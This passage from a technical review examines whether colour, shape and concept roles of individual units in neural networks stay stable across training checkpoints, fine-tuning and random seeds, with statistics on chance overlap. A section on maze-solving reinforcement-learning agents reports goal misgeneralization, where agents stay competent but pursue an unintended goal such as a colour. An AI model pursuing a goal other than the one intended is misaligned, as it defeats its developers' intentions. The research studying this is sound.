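|---|---|---|---|
| Colour at epoch 10 | 36 | 24 | 60 |
| Not colour at epoch 10 | 24 | 116 | 140 |
| Total | 60 | 140 | 200 |

Even if the two sets of colour units had nothing to do with each other, they would share some members by chance. Colour units make up 30% of the layer, so chance alone would put about 30% of the original 60, or 18 units, in the later set. The usual correction compares the overlap beyond chance with the largest possible overlap beyond chance:

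(36 − 18) / (60 − 18) = 0.43

The result is 1 if every colour unit keeps its role and 0 if the overlap is no better than chance. If the number of colour units differs between checkpoints, the general formula is (p − c)/(1 − c), where p is the share of all units that get the same classification twice and c is the share that would do so by chance. Here p is 0.76 and c is 0.58, which again gives 0.43. Reporting only that 76% of units kept their classification would make colour units seem much more stable, because most of that agreement comes from units that were not selective for colour at either checkpoint.

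The researcher should also correlate the scores themselves, because the correlation and the table can give different results. If every unit's colour score fell by 0.1 between the checkpoints, the correlation would be 1, but with a cut-off of 0.40, every unit that had scored between 0.40 and 0.50 would lose its colour role.

Some of the 24 losses may be measurement error. To estimate how many, the researcher can score one checkpoint twice, using new images the second time. This applies the idea of split-half reliability to roles. Suppose only 45 of the 60 colour units score as colour the second time. The network is the same in both scorings, so error alone could explain 15 of the 24 losses.

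Real change probably accounts for more than the other 9 losses, because a unit near the cut-off can cross it through error, real change or both. If the scores follow a bell curve, an overlap of 36 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.64 between the checkpoints, and an overlap of 45 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.86 between two scorings of the same checkpoint. Dividing 0.64 by 0.86 gives an estimated correlation of 0.74 between error-free scores. With that correlation, about 40 of the 60 units would keep the role and 20 would lose it.

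A third checkpoint helps to distinguish measurement error from real change. Error should affect a comparison of epochs 10 and 20 about as much as one of epochs 10 and 90, whereas real changes usually add up over time. If 45 of the colour units at epoch 10 are still colour units at epoch 20, 41 at epoch 50 and 36 at epoch 90, their roles are drifting. Because changes add up, a researcher who wants to know whether change slows down should compare pairs of checkpoints that are equally far apart.

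### Labels over time in AlexNet

In the Network Dissection snapshots of AlexNet, object and part detectors began to appear at about 10,000 training steps. Zhou and colleagues found no evidence that individual units in conv5 switch from one category of concept to another. For example, units did not become texture or material detectors before they became object or part detectors.

They also followed six units individually. One already detected snowy mountains at step 2,446. Two others changed labels, unit 74 from roads to cars and unit 108 from roads to aeroplanes. Roads, cars and aeroplanes are all objects, so neither unit changed category.

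The units may have changed less than their labels did. Cars stand on roads, and aeroplanes often stand on tarmac. If a unit responds to a car and a wide area around it, the pixels it marks may match "road" better than "car". A slight narrowing of the response can then change the label from "road" to "car", even if the unit was responding to cars all along.

These snapshots cannot show whether units move between colour and shape, because shape is not among Network Dissection's six categories. If a unit stopped responding to red patches and began responding to round outlines, its label might change from "red" to "ball", which would count as a move from colour to object, or it might lose its label. A unit could also keep the label "tomato" while its response depended first on the colour and later on the outline, and Network Dissection would then show it as stable although its role had changed.

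### From simple patterns to objects

A later study, *Concept-Monitor* (Khan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2023), did find units that changed category as a ResNet-18 trained on scenes for 40 epochs. After one epoch, units in the last block responded to lines, patterns and textures (unit 168, for instance, was labelled "zigzagged"), and none had an object or scene label. Object and scene detectors appeared later.

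Khan and colleagues scored each unit against a list of words and used all the scores, not just the best label, to place the unit in a space where words with similar meanings lie close together. They turned the scores into weights that add up to 1, then took the weighted average of the words' positions. A unit whose weight is split equally between "car" and "road" lies halfway between the two. A small change in its scores moves it only slightly, even if its best label changes.

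On this map, the units start close together, spread out early in training and then mostly stay where they are. Two of the three units that Khan and colleagues tracked reached their final positions by about epoch 10 and kept their concepts for the remaining 30 epochs.

The disagreement with Zhou and colleagues probably doesn't come from the labelling method, because Khan and colleagues report consistent observations when they used Network Dissection to label the units. The networks may differ. Another possibility is that early units in AlexNet responded to simple patterns that didn't match any labelled texture closely enough to pass the detection threshold. They would then have gone from no label to an object label, without an intermediate stage that Zhou and colleagues could see.

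Concept-Monitor has a category for colour but none for shape, so it doesn't answer the main question either. But its results suggest that the roles of deep units at an early checkpoint predict their final roles poorly, while their roles a quarter of the way through training may predict them fairly well.

Some units' histories involve colour and shape more directly. In *Concept Evolution in Deep Learning Training*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2022) compared units by the ten images that excite each one most, counting units with the same top images as similar. In VGG-16, one unit's concept changed from "orange circles" to "hand". In InceptionV3, another unit responded first to dark backgrounds, then to a circle with a dark eye, and finally to a head with a dark eye. The InceptionV3 unit seems to have kept its preference for something dark while adding an increasingly specific shape, so it would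 be misleading to describe the change as "from colour to shape". A factorial test would probably show its colour share shrinking as the interaction between colour and shape grew.

Park and colleagues also tested whether such changes affect the network's performance. They first estimated how much each unit's change helped the network recognise a given class. For the "orange circles" unit, the change favoured the class "bow tie" in 92% of bow-tie images, most of which show a person wearing one. They then took the network at a later epoch, replaced some units' activations with those from an earlier epoch, and measured how much accuracy fell.

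In VGG-16, InceptionV3 and ConvNeXt, undoing the quarter of changes with the highest estimates reduced accuracy more than undoing a random quarter. The random quarter serves as a control because putting old activations into a newer network is itself disruptive. Undoing the quarter with the lowest estimates sometimes raised accuracy for the class in question. The changes are therefore not all noise, though some of them do nothing for a particular class.

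How much units change also depends on how the network is trained. When Park and colleagues removed dropout from VGG-16, which made it overfit its training images, its units moved about 40% less while training accuracy rose from roughly 50% to 75%. A stability figure from one network may therefore not apply to another with the same architecture.

### When a unit's top image changes

An early study of how units develop shows that a single image can be misleading. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, trained a network similar to AlexNet for 70 epochs. For a random selection of units, they found the training image that activated each unit most strongly at each of eight points between epochs 1 and 64. They then traced the activation back through the layers to show which parts of the image had caused it.

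Zeiler and Fergus found that units in the lower layers settled within a few epochs, while those in the upper layers developed only after 40 to 50. Some units' visualizations changed abruptly from one epoch to the next. Zeiler and Fergus say this happens when a different image starts to excite the unit most.

A tiny change in the unit can cause such a jump. Suppose a ripe tomato activates the unit at 10.0 and a red lamp at 9.9. If a few more training steps change these to 9.9 and 10.0, the top image switches from the tomato to the lamp, although the unit responds to almost the same things as before. A set of 100 top crops is less sensitive to such small changes, and a correlation over all images is much less sensitive.

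A unit can continue to detect gardens while the garden image that activates it most strongly changes. This may also explain why Zeiler and Fergus found that upper layers take so long to settle, whereas Khan and colleagues saw deep units keep their concepts from about epoch 10. The two studies also used different networks and training schedules, so their epoch numbers are not directly comparable.

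If lower layers do settle first, colour roles may be more stable than shape roles on average, simply because more of the colour units are in the lower layers. A fair comparison would use colour and shape units from the same layer.

### Counting the units that switch

The histories of individual units cannot show how common changes of role are. In *Learning-induced reorganization of number neurons and emergence of numerical representations*, Mistry, Strock and colleagues (2023) counted such changes in a convolutional network, but for a different property, the number of dots in an image. They started with a variant of CORnet-S that could already recognise objects, then trained it for 50 epochs to name the number of dots, from one to nine. The network's four layers are named after areas of the brain.

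Before this training, some neurons already responded most to a particular number. Mistry and colleagues called a neuron selective if its activation depended on the number but not on conditions such as the size of the dots. The table shows what happened to these neurons.

| Layer | Kept its preferred number | Switched to another number | Lost its selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | 14.5% | 19% | 66% |
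| V2 | 17.2% | 27% | 56% |
| V3 | 6.1% | 23% | 71% |
| IPS (last) | 2.9% | 17% | 80% |

The last column depends heavily on which neurons are counted. When Mistry and colleagues included neurons that respond to both the number and other conditions, almost none in the last layer lost their sensitivity to number, while 86% switched preference and 13.6% kept it. Many of the neurons that seemed to lose the role had apparently started responding to other conditions as well. The same could happen with colour, where a pure colour unit that starts to respond to shape would no longer count as one, even if it stayed just as sensitive to colour.

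If preferences were evenly spread across the nine possible numbers, about 11% of these neurons would keep theirs by chance. The 13.6% in the last layer is barely higher. In V2, 33.5% kept their preferred number and 41% switched, so the earlier layers preserved considerably more preferences.

These figures describe the effect of a new task, so they probably overstate how much units change when the task stays the same. Changes during the number training are more relevant. At any epoch, more than half of the selective neurons in each layer were transient, meaning that their preference arose during the number training and disappeared before it ended. This turnover continued after accuracy had levelled off. Accuracy was 97.5% after five epochs and 99.6% after fifty.

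Some of the turnover may be measurement error, because a neuron close to the threshold for statistical significance can pass at one epoch and fail at the next. Mistry and colleagues also counted each position in an activation map as a separate neuron, which gives about 25,000 neurons in the last layer alone. A score for a whole filter combines all the positions in its map and would probably be steadier. Even so, their result is a reason not to assume that roles are fixed once accuracy stops improving.

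### Single units or combined dimensions

Single units may be the wrong thing to follow. In *Learning dynamics reveal the natural basis of visual representation*, Chen and Bonner (2026) trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet and compared how single units and *principal components* developed. A principal component is a weighted combination of all the units in a layer. The first component captures as much of the variation in the layer's activations as one combination can, and each later component captures as much as possible of what remains.

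Chen and Bonner calculated the components from the fully trained network and then measured the same combinations at every earlier epoch. Components with high variance were almost complete after one epoch, while those with low variance developed gradually, and some did not settle until the final epochs. Single units showed no such order, with no clear division between those that developed early and those that developed late. Chen and Bonner conclude that the components are the natural basis for studying how a network learns.

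The result doesn't mean that single units are unstable. Each unit is a mixture of components, so it should develop partly early and partly late. Suppose 60% of every unit's final variance comes from components that are complete after one epoch, and the rest comes from components that are still absent. Every unit's activations after that epoch would then correlate at √0.6, or about 0.77, with their final values. No unit would stand out as early or late, although the components would differ sharply in when they developed.

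Differences in variance alone could also produce some of the order in which components seem to emerge. If the activations at an early epoch equalled the final ones plus the same amount of random variation in every direction, components with high variance would look closer to their final form than those with low variance. With a random variance of 1, a component with a variance of 9 would have a correlation of 0.95 with its final form, but one with a variance of 0.25 would have a correlation of only 0.45. The size of this effect depends on how one measures whether a component has emerged.

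Chen and Bonner did not measure colour or shape. If a few high-variance components contain most of a layer's colour information, that information could be present after one epoch while the colour scores of single units continue to change. A researcher could check this by training a classifier to read colour from the layer at one checkpoint and testing it at later checkpoints. If the classifier remains accurate while many units change roles, the layer's combined colour signal is more stable than the roles of its units.

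In the rotation test on AlexNet, single units matched far more concepts than random mixtures of units did, which is still a reason to score single units. They can therefore be better for naming what a network detects, even if components are better for describing the order in which it learns.

### Persistent and changing neurons in language models

Researchers have measured persistence more thoroughly in language models, with results that seem to conflict. In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) compared five separately trained copies of GPT-2 Small at 100,000, 200,000 and 300,000 training steps. They call a neuron *universal* if it behaves much like some neuron in another copy. To test this, they find the neuron's highest correlation with any neuron in the other copy, over 5 million tokens (words or pieces of words), and subtract the highest correlation they get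 after randomly mixing the neurons in each layer of that copy. The neuron is universal if the difference exceeds 0.5.

About 5% of neurons passed this test. More than 80% of those passed it again at the next checkpoint, rising to more than 90% in the last two layers. This is strong persistence, since chance would give only 5% or 6%.

*Representational drift in a code model* (Wilam, 2026) found the opposite for OpenCoder-1.5B, a model that writes code. It followed 169 elements of Python, such as the word "for" at the start of a loop. For each element, Wilam ranked the model's 147,456 neurons by how much more they respond when the element is used normally than when the same word appears elsewhere, for instance in a comment. The top 5% are the element's *carriers*.

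Wilam could test the model's behaviour directly for 16 elements whose grammar largely determines what comes next. The model's error at those places stopped falling within the first 4% of training. But for all 169 elements, the carriers were still changing at the last checkpoint. Late in training, about half of an element's carriers dropped out of the top 5% within 50,000 to 100,000 steps.

Measurement error explains only part of this. When Wilam scored the same checkpoint with two sets of prompts, 16% of the carriers differed. Wilam also inserted artificial cases of carriers settling abruptly into the data, and the method detected 99% of them. If real carriers had settled this way between 4% and roughly three-quarters of the way through training, the study would almost certainly have found it.

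As the carriers changed during training, so did the neurons the model depended on. At the end of training, removing the current carriers raised the error by 0.40 nats more than removing random neurons did. Removing the neurons that had been carriers at the 4% mark raised it by only 0.14 nats more, which is too little to distinguish from no difference. However, 57% of the neurons that left a set later returned to it, while only 17% of similar neurons that had been outside it later entered, so new neurons did not steadily replace old ones.

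The two studies define persistence differently. Nandan and colleagues count a neuron as persisting if it still resembles some neuron in another copy of the model, whatever it responds to and even if the match is a different neuron than before. Their test covers only the 5% of neurons that several training runs tend to produce, which are likely to be unusually stable. Wilam counts a neuron as persisting only if it remains among the strongest responders to one particular element. A neuron that drops from 7,000th to 8,000th place therefore leaves the set of 7,373 carriers, though it may still respond to the element and qualify as universal. Wilam reports that such narrow crossings make up about a third of the turnover, and that stricter cut-offs lead to the same conclusion.

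A colour role is closer to Wilam's definition, because it concerns a unit's response to one named property. But a colour unit, unlike a carrier, does not have to outrank the other units. If the role depends on a fixed score, a unit can keep it even when other units become more colour-selective.

### Why units might keep changing

In *Stochastic Gradient Descent-Induced Drift of Representation in a Two-Layer Neural Network*, Pashakhanloo and Koulakov (2023) proposed a theory of how units can keep changing after a network has learned its task. They analysed a simple network that does not set negative values to zero. Many different sets of weights give this network the same output. Each training step uses only a sample of the data, so the steps are slightly random. Training corrects changes that make the output worse, but changes that leave the output unchanged go uncorrected and add up to a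 random walk over time.

Training could rotate a pure colour unit and a pure shape unit into two equal mixtures of colour and shape. The next layer can undo the rotation, so the network's outputs stay the same although both units have lost their roles.

In this theory, the network's responses to frequent inputs drift more slowly. Wilam tested a version of this prediction and found that the carriers of common Python elements changed no more slowly than those of rare ones. The carriers also changed more slowly as training went on, which a free random walk would not explain. Wilam favours the explanation that many sets of neurons can do the same job and that training moves among them within limits that tighten.

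Convolutional image classifiers are probably less prone to this kind of drift. Most set negative sums to zero separately in each unit, so the next layer cannot simply undo a rotation. Their training also usually ends with a much lower learning rate, which makes the random steps smaller. In a branch of the code model's training where the learning rate fell, the carriers of all 169 elements changed more slowly, but the training data changed at the same time, so either could be the cause. Colour and shape roles may therefore be most stable in the last epochs, after the learning rate has dropped.

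## Fine-tuning and retraining from a different random seed

Fine-tuning a network on a new task may change a unit's role, even if that role had settled by the end of the original training. Fine-tuning keeps the same units, so a researcher can compare each one before and after, as with checkpoints from a single run. Retraining from a different random seed produces new units, so a researcher can only check whether the same kinds of unit appear again.

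### Half of the units keep their concept

Zhou and colleagues trained one AlexNet to classify objects in ImageNet and then fine-tuned it to classify scenes in Places. They trained a second AlexNet in the opposite order. They compared the Network Dissection labels of the 256 units in the last convolutional layer before and after fine-tuning. The label stayed the same for 139 units (54%) in the network fine-tuned on Places and for 135 units (53%) in the one fine-tuned on ImageNet.

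They then sorted the 117 units that changed in the first network by what the old and new concepts had in common.

| Similarity between old and new concept | Units | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 47 | 40% |
| Texture | 31 | 26% |
| Colour | 18 | 15% |
| Type of object | 13 | 11% |
| No clear similarity | 8 | 7% |

Unit 15 first detected white dogs, then its best label became "white" and later "crystalline", and by the end it detected waterfalls. Two other dog units became detectors for horses and cows, which are common in scenes such as pastures and corrals. In the network fine-tuned from Places to ImageNet, several units became dog detectors, including one that had responded to hair.

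A white dog and a waterfall share little except their whiteness and perhaps a stringy texture. Unit 15 may have responded to white things throughout. If so, its colour score would hardly have changed, even though it is one of the 117. Similarly, a unit that switched from dogs to cows may have kept responding to a four-legged outline. Colour and shape roles may therefore survive fine-tuning more often than object labels do.

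The table is only weak evidence for this, because Zhou and colleagues say they grouped the units by "concept similarity" but give no rule for judging it. The groups also overlap, since a dog and a cow are similar in both shape and type. Almost any two things have something in common, so a useful control would be to pair the old concept of one unit with the new concept of another at random. People would then sort the real and random pairs without knowing which are which. If 30% of the random pairs also counted as similar in shape, about 35 of the 47 units in that group could be there by chance.

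The 18 units with similar colours outnumber the 12 colour units that people had described in the same layer of a scene-trained AlexNet. Some of the 18 probably had object labels but depended partly on colour.

Some of the 117 changes may also be small. The two groups add up to all 256 units, so they seem to include units whose best label was a poor fit. A slight change in such a unit's response can be enough to change its label, just as it can between two checkpoints.

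Some units change roles even when the task stays the same, so measuring the effect of the new task requires another control. A researcher could train a second copy of the network on its original images, for the same number of steps and with the same learning rate, then subtract the number of units that change roles in that copy from the number that change in the fine-tuned network.

The number of different object detectors fell at first and then kept rising during fine-tuning from ImageNet to Places, which suggests that some units lost their old concept before they acquired a new one. The number fell slowly during fine-tuning from Places to ImageNet.

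Measuring accuracy would not reveal these changes. The fine-tuned networks were almost as accurate as networks trained from scratch, and they reached that level faster. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) reports a similar mismatch in 20 pairs of networks. The networks in each pair had different training histories, then went through the same final stage of 10,000 updates. Their average accuracies after this stage were 98.6% and 98.5%, but a score for the difference between their internal representations remained clearly above zero. A network's earlier training can therefore have lasting effects on its units that an accuracy test would not detect.

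### Why CLIP is not an example of fine-tuning

CLIP has a slightly smaller share of colour-selective units than object-recognition networks. Arias and colleagues suggest this is because CLIP's image network first learned ImageNet, and later training on captions turned some colour units into pattern units that help it read.

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) reports that CLIP was trained from scratch, not from ImageNet weights, so it could not have lost colour units learned from ImageNet. The comparison is between separate training runs that also differ in their images, task and details of architecture. Any of these differences, or chance variation between runs, could explain a slightly smaller share of colour units.

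The same problem affects Arias and colleagues' argument about hue. There were no earlier hue preferences for the later training to preserve, so the close match between the hues of CLIP's units and those of ImageNet can't prove, as they claim, that this training left such preferences largely intact.

The idea about reading could still be right in a weaker form, because a network that learns from captions may develop more units that respond to letters from the start. To test whether captions change existing colour units, a researcher would have to fine-tune an ImageNet-trained network on captions and compute every unit's colour index before and after.

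### Matching units between two runs

Swapping two filters in a layer, along with the weights that the next layer applies to their outputs, does not change what the network computes. A layer of 96 units therefore has about 10¹⁵⁰ equivalent orders, and the random seed determines which one training produces.

Comparing units by index across seeds is meaningless. If 30% of the units in each run are colour units, about 30% of the colour units in the first run will by chance have the same index as a colour unit in the second, even if both runs learned identical filters in different orders.

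One solution is to match the units by their activations. Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, trained four networks based on AlexNet from different random weights. Their accuracies were almost equal, from 58.65% to 58.84%. For every unit in one network, Li and colleagues calculated the correlation between its activations on the ImageNet validation images and those of each unit in the same layer of another network. They then paired the units in two ways:

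- Each unit gets the partner with which it correlates best, even if several units share that partner.
- Each unit gets a partner of its own, with the pairs chosen to make the sum of the correlations as large as possible.

In the first layer, correlations between matched units ranged from nearly 1 down to about 0.3, even when several units could share a partner. Some filters appeared almost unchanged in both networks, while others had no close counterpart. Average correlations were highest in the first layer and lowest in the fourth. A lack of candidates does not explain the poorer matches in the fourth layer, since each unit there has 384 possible partners, compared with 96 in the first.

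When the second way of pairing could not give a unit its best match, the match it gave was often much worse. Li and colleagues suggest that this is because the networks use different numbers of units for the same thing. If one network has six filters for faces and the other has five, the sixth filter is paired with an almost unrelated one.

Later work with a stricter criterion found less agreement. *Non-uniqueness phenomenon of object representation in modelling IT cortex* (Wang and colleagues, 2019) compared VGG networks, and also ResNets, that differed only in their starting weights. Very few neurons in a layer had outputs that a linear combination of the other network's neurons could reproduce within a set error. This result and the earlier one conflict less than they seem to, because two units with a correlation of 0.9 look like a good match, but one still leaves 19% of the other's variance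 unexplained, which a tight limit on error would not allow.

Li and colleagues did not score colour or shape. With matched pairs, a researcher could build the same kind of table as for two checkpoints, using each unit's match in place of the same unit at the later checkpoint. Only well-matched pairs are informative, but the researcher should also report how many units were left out, because those units do not recur. Matching units by their responses to photographs could also pair a unit that responds to red with one that responds to tomatoes, so images that vary colour and shape independently would be better.

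### Counting units instead

The other solution is to count how many units of each kind a network has, without tracking individual units. When Zhou and colleagues retrained their scene-recognising AlexNet three times from different starting weights, the resulting networks had similar numbers of detectors and detected similar numbers of distinct concepts.

Two networks, like two checkpoints, can have similar unit totals but detect different things, so for colour a researcher should also report the number of units for each hue.

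Repeated runs also show how large a difference between two networks must be before it is unlikely to be due to chance. Suppose each of 256 units has a 5% chance of becoming a colour unit, independently of the others. The average count is then 12.8, with a standard deviation of about 3.5, so chance alone could easily produce 10 colour units in one run and 16 in another. Any difference between CLIP and object-recognition networks needs to be compared with this variation between runs.

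### AlexNet's colour and edge branches

The best evidence that colour units recur comes from AlexNet's first layer. Its designers split the network into two branches to train it on two graphics processors. Each branch has 48 of the 96 first-layer filters, and the branches exchange no information until after the second layer. After training, the filters in one branch respond mostly to colour, and those in the other mostly to black-and-white edges and stripes.

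*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016), a blog post about the 2012 paper of the same name, quotes the designers as writing that this specialisation occurs in every run, whatever the starting weights. They do not say how many runs they made or whether colour always ended up in the same branch. The branches have the same design, so chance presumably decides which one responds to colour.

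Voss and colleagues (2021) confirm in *Branch Specialization* that the split returns when AlexNet is retrained. They also found it in other architectures whose first few layers have two branches, and in networks trained on Places instead of ImageNet. The colour group therefore does not depend on a particular seed or image dataset.

They suggest that training reinforces an early difference between the branches. If the second layer of a branch happens to use colour, training favours changes to that branch's first layer that supply more of it, which makes colour still more useful to the second layer. They did not test this intuition.

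In InceptionV1, whose first layers are not divided into branches, the largest pattern in how strongly first-layer units connect to second-layer units separated colour units from black-and-white ones. This was true both after training on ImageNet and after training on Places. Branches thus seem to make visible a grouping that ordinary networks also have.

The concentration is even clearer in a later layer of InceptionV1, where all nine units that distinguish colour from black and white are in a single branch. That branch holds only 32 of the layer's 256 units, and the probability of this happening by chance is less than one in 100 million. Its filters are larger than those in the other branches, which may contribute. But the corresponding branch of the next layer has equally large filters and specialises in curves, so filter size alone does not explain the concentration.

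These results give good reason to expect about half of an AlexNet's first-layer units to respond mainly to colour in any run, but they concern groups of units and do not show that each filter has an exact counterpart in another run. They also cannot be extended to shape units in deeper layers, because black-and-white edges are not whole outlines.

### Colour or shape in maze agents

The largest experiment on colour, shape and random seeds measures agents' behaviour instead of the responses of individual units. It follows up a result from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021). In goal misgeneralization, an agent remains competent in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. One of their agents, a program controlled by a convolutional network, learned from rewards to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When they gave it a choice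 between a yellow gem and a red line, it went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, which suggests that it had learned to look for the colour. They report that such behaviour was consistent across several seeds.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that the test was flawed because the agent often couldn't see the line and so could hardly choose it. The program shrinks each picture of the maze before the agent receives it, and this made the line invisible about half of the time but the gem only about 20% of the time.

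A simpler version of the experiment used small mazes, pure colours and objects that were always visible. Each setting had 100 trained agents that differed only in their random seed, which determined both the starting weights and the training mazes. Every agent was then tested on the same 1,000 new mazes. Agents reached an invisible object first about 20% of the time by walking over it by chance, so reaching one object first 80% of the time counts as a full preference for it.

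Most agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, as in the original study, though several had no preference. When the line was green, many of the same agents preferred it, while others still chose the gem. Both groups navigated the mazes competently.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek explain this by the way computers store colour. Yellow is full red plus full green, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line through either channel. On a black background, the objects would then appear as follows:

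| Channel the agent uses | Red line | Green line | Yellow gem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | visible | invisible | visible |
| Green | invisible | visible | visible |

An agent that uses only the red or only the green channel has to choose the gem over a line of the other colour. The original mazes had textured backgrounds whose colours were unevenly distributed across the channels, which may be why red and green lines gave different results. With 100 new agents and black backgrounds, the results for the two lines were much more similar.

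The explanation also implies that agents that prefer a green line to a red one should prefer the yellow gem to the red line. A regression across the 100 agents supports this, as the first preference accounts for 56% of the variation in the second (R² = 0.56). Measurement error cannot explain much of the rest, because with 1,000 mazes the standard error of a preference is at most 1.6 percentage points. Part of the rest may arise because a straight line fits these preferences poorly when many are near 0% or 100%.

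Shape may still affect choices under the channel explanation. In the green channel, a green line and a yellow gem are equally bright and differ only in shape. An agent that used only this channel and ignored shape should choose each about half the time, yet many agents preferred the line. They must also have responded to its shape or avoided objects containing red. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, as expected if it responded to shape first and colour second.

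Another 100 agents learned to reach a red line on a black background, where only the red channel is useful. When they were offered a yellow line and a red gem, about half pursued the line and half the gem. Both objects are equally bright in the red channel, so the choice of channel cannot have caused the split. Ramanauskas and Şimşek say they cannot explain this result.

They also trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which is visible in all three colour channels, and looked for unusual behaviour in 11 tests. Only one agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. Another did worse than random movement when both lines had a single pure colour. These outliers are real differences between seeds, but it is uncertain how often they occur. One case in 512 is compatible with a true rate from about 0.005% to 1.1%, and a search through many tests is likely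 to find something odd.

### The missing unit measurement

None of these experiments recorded activations in the agents' units, so the channel explanation is inferred from the agents' choices. Testing it would require each convolutional unit's activations for the same line drawn in pure red and in pure green on black. A researcher could then calculate how much more strongly each agent's units respond in total to green than to red. If the explanation is right, this difference should predict which line the agent chooses.

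Ablation would be a stricter test. If an agent relies on its green-responsive units, setting them to zero should make it lose track of green lines, while removing equally active red-responsive units should have much less effect. Adding gems in the same colours as the lines would let researchers measure how much of each unit's response depends on colour, on shape and on the interaction between them. This might also explain why some agents do not fit the channel account.

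Similar agents are small enough for this kind of work. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) examines the internals of another agent by Langosco and colleagues, which has 15 convolutional layers. That agent had learned to find cheese that was always near the top-right corner, so the study concerns location rather than colour. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) also uses a version of the cheese maze.

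### When shape wins, and what a second task leaves behind

Brown and Young (2026) later found the opposite preference in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained convolutional agents to reach one of 12 objects, which combined three colours with four shapes, then tested them on pairs of objects, including new colours and shapes. On average, shape influenced the agents' choices more than colour did.

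Preferences differed widely between features, which the average does not show. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red things, but one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red things to diamonds. In a model that Brown and Young fitted to all their agents, the strength of each feature was 8.9 for the cross, 6.1 for the ring and the plus sign, 4.8 for blue, 4.5 for red, 3.5 for the diamond and 1.6 for black, which was also the colour of the walls. Whether such agents prefer colour or shape overall therefore depends on which colours and shapes the experimenter chose.

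Object size may explain part of the disagreement with Langosco and colleagues. Their objects often covered only one to four pixels after shrinking, which left little shape to recognise, whereas Brown and Young gave every object a square of 16 by 16 pixels.

Brown and Young also trained 96 agents on a second goal after the first, which is a form of fine-tuning. The agents still favoured features of their first goal, even when the second goal did not share them. When both goals were red, for example, the preference for red grew stronger and the agent learned less about the new shape. A model based on both goals predicted the agents' choices with an average error of 0.151, compared with 0.204 for a model based only on the second goal and 0.368 for random guessing.

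This persistence resembles that of the AlexNet units that kept their concept, but it may have a different cause. An agent could keep its preference for red even if different units came to detect red. Brown and Young used only one seed for each sequence of goals. Their averages over many agents are fairly reliable, but a difference between two particular agents could be due to the seed, as the 100 agents trained on the same yellow line show.
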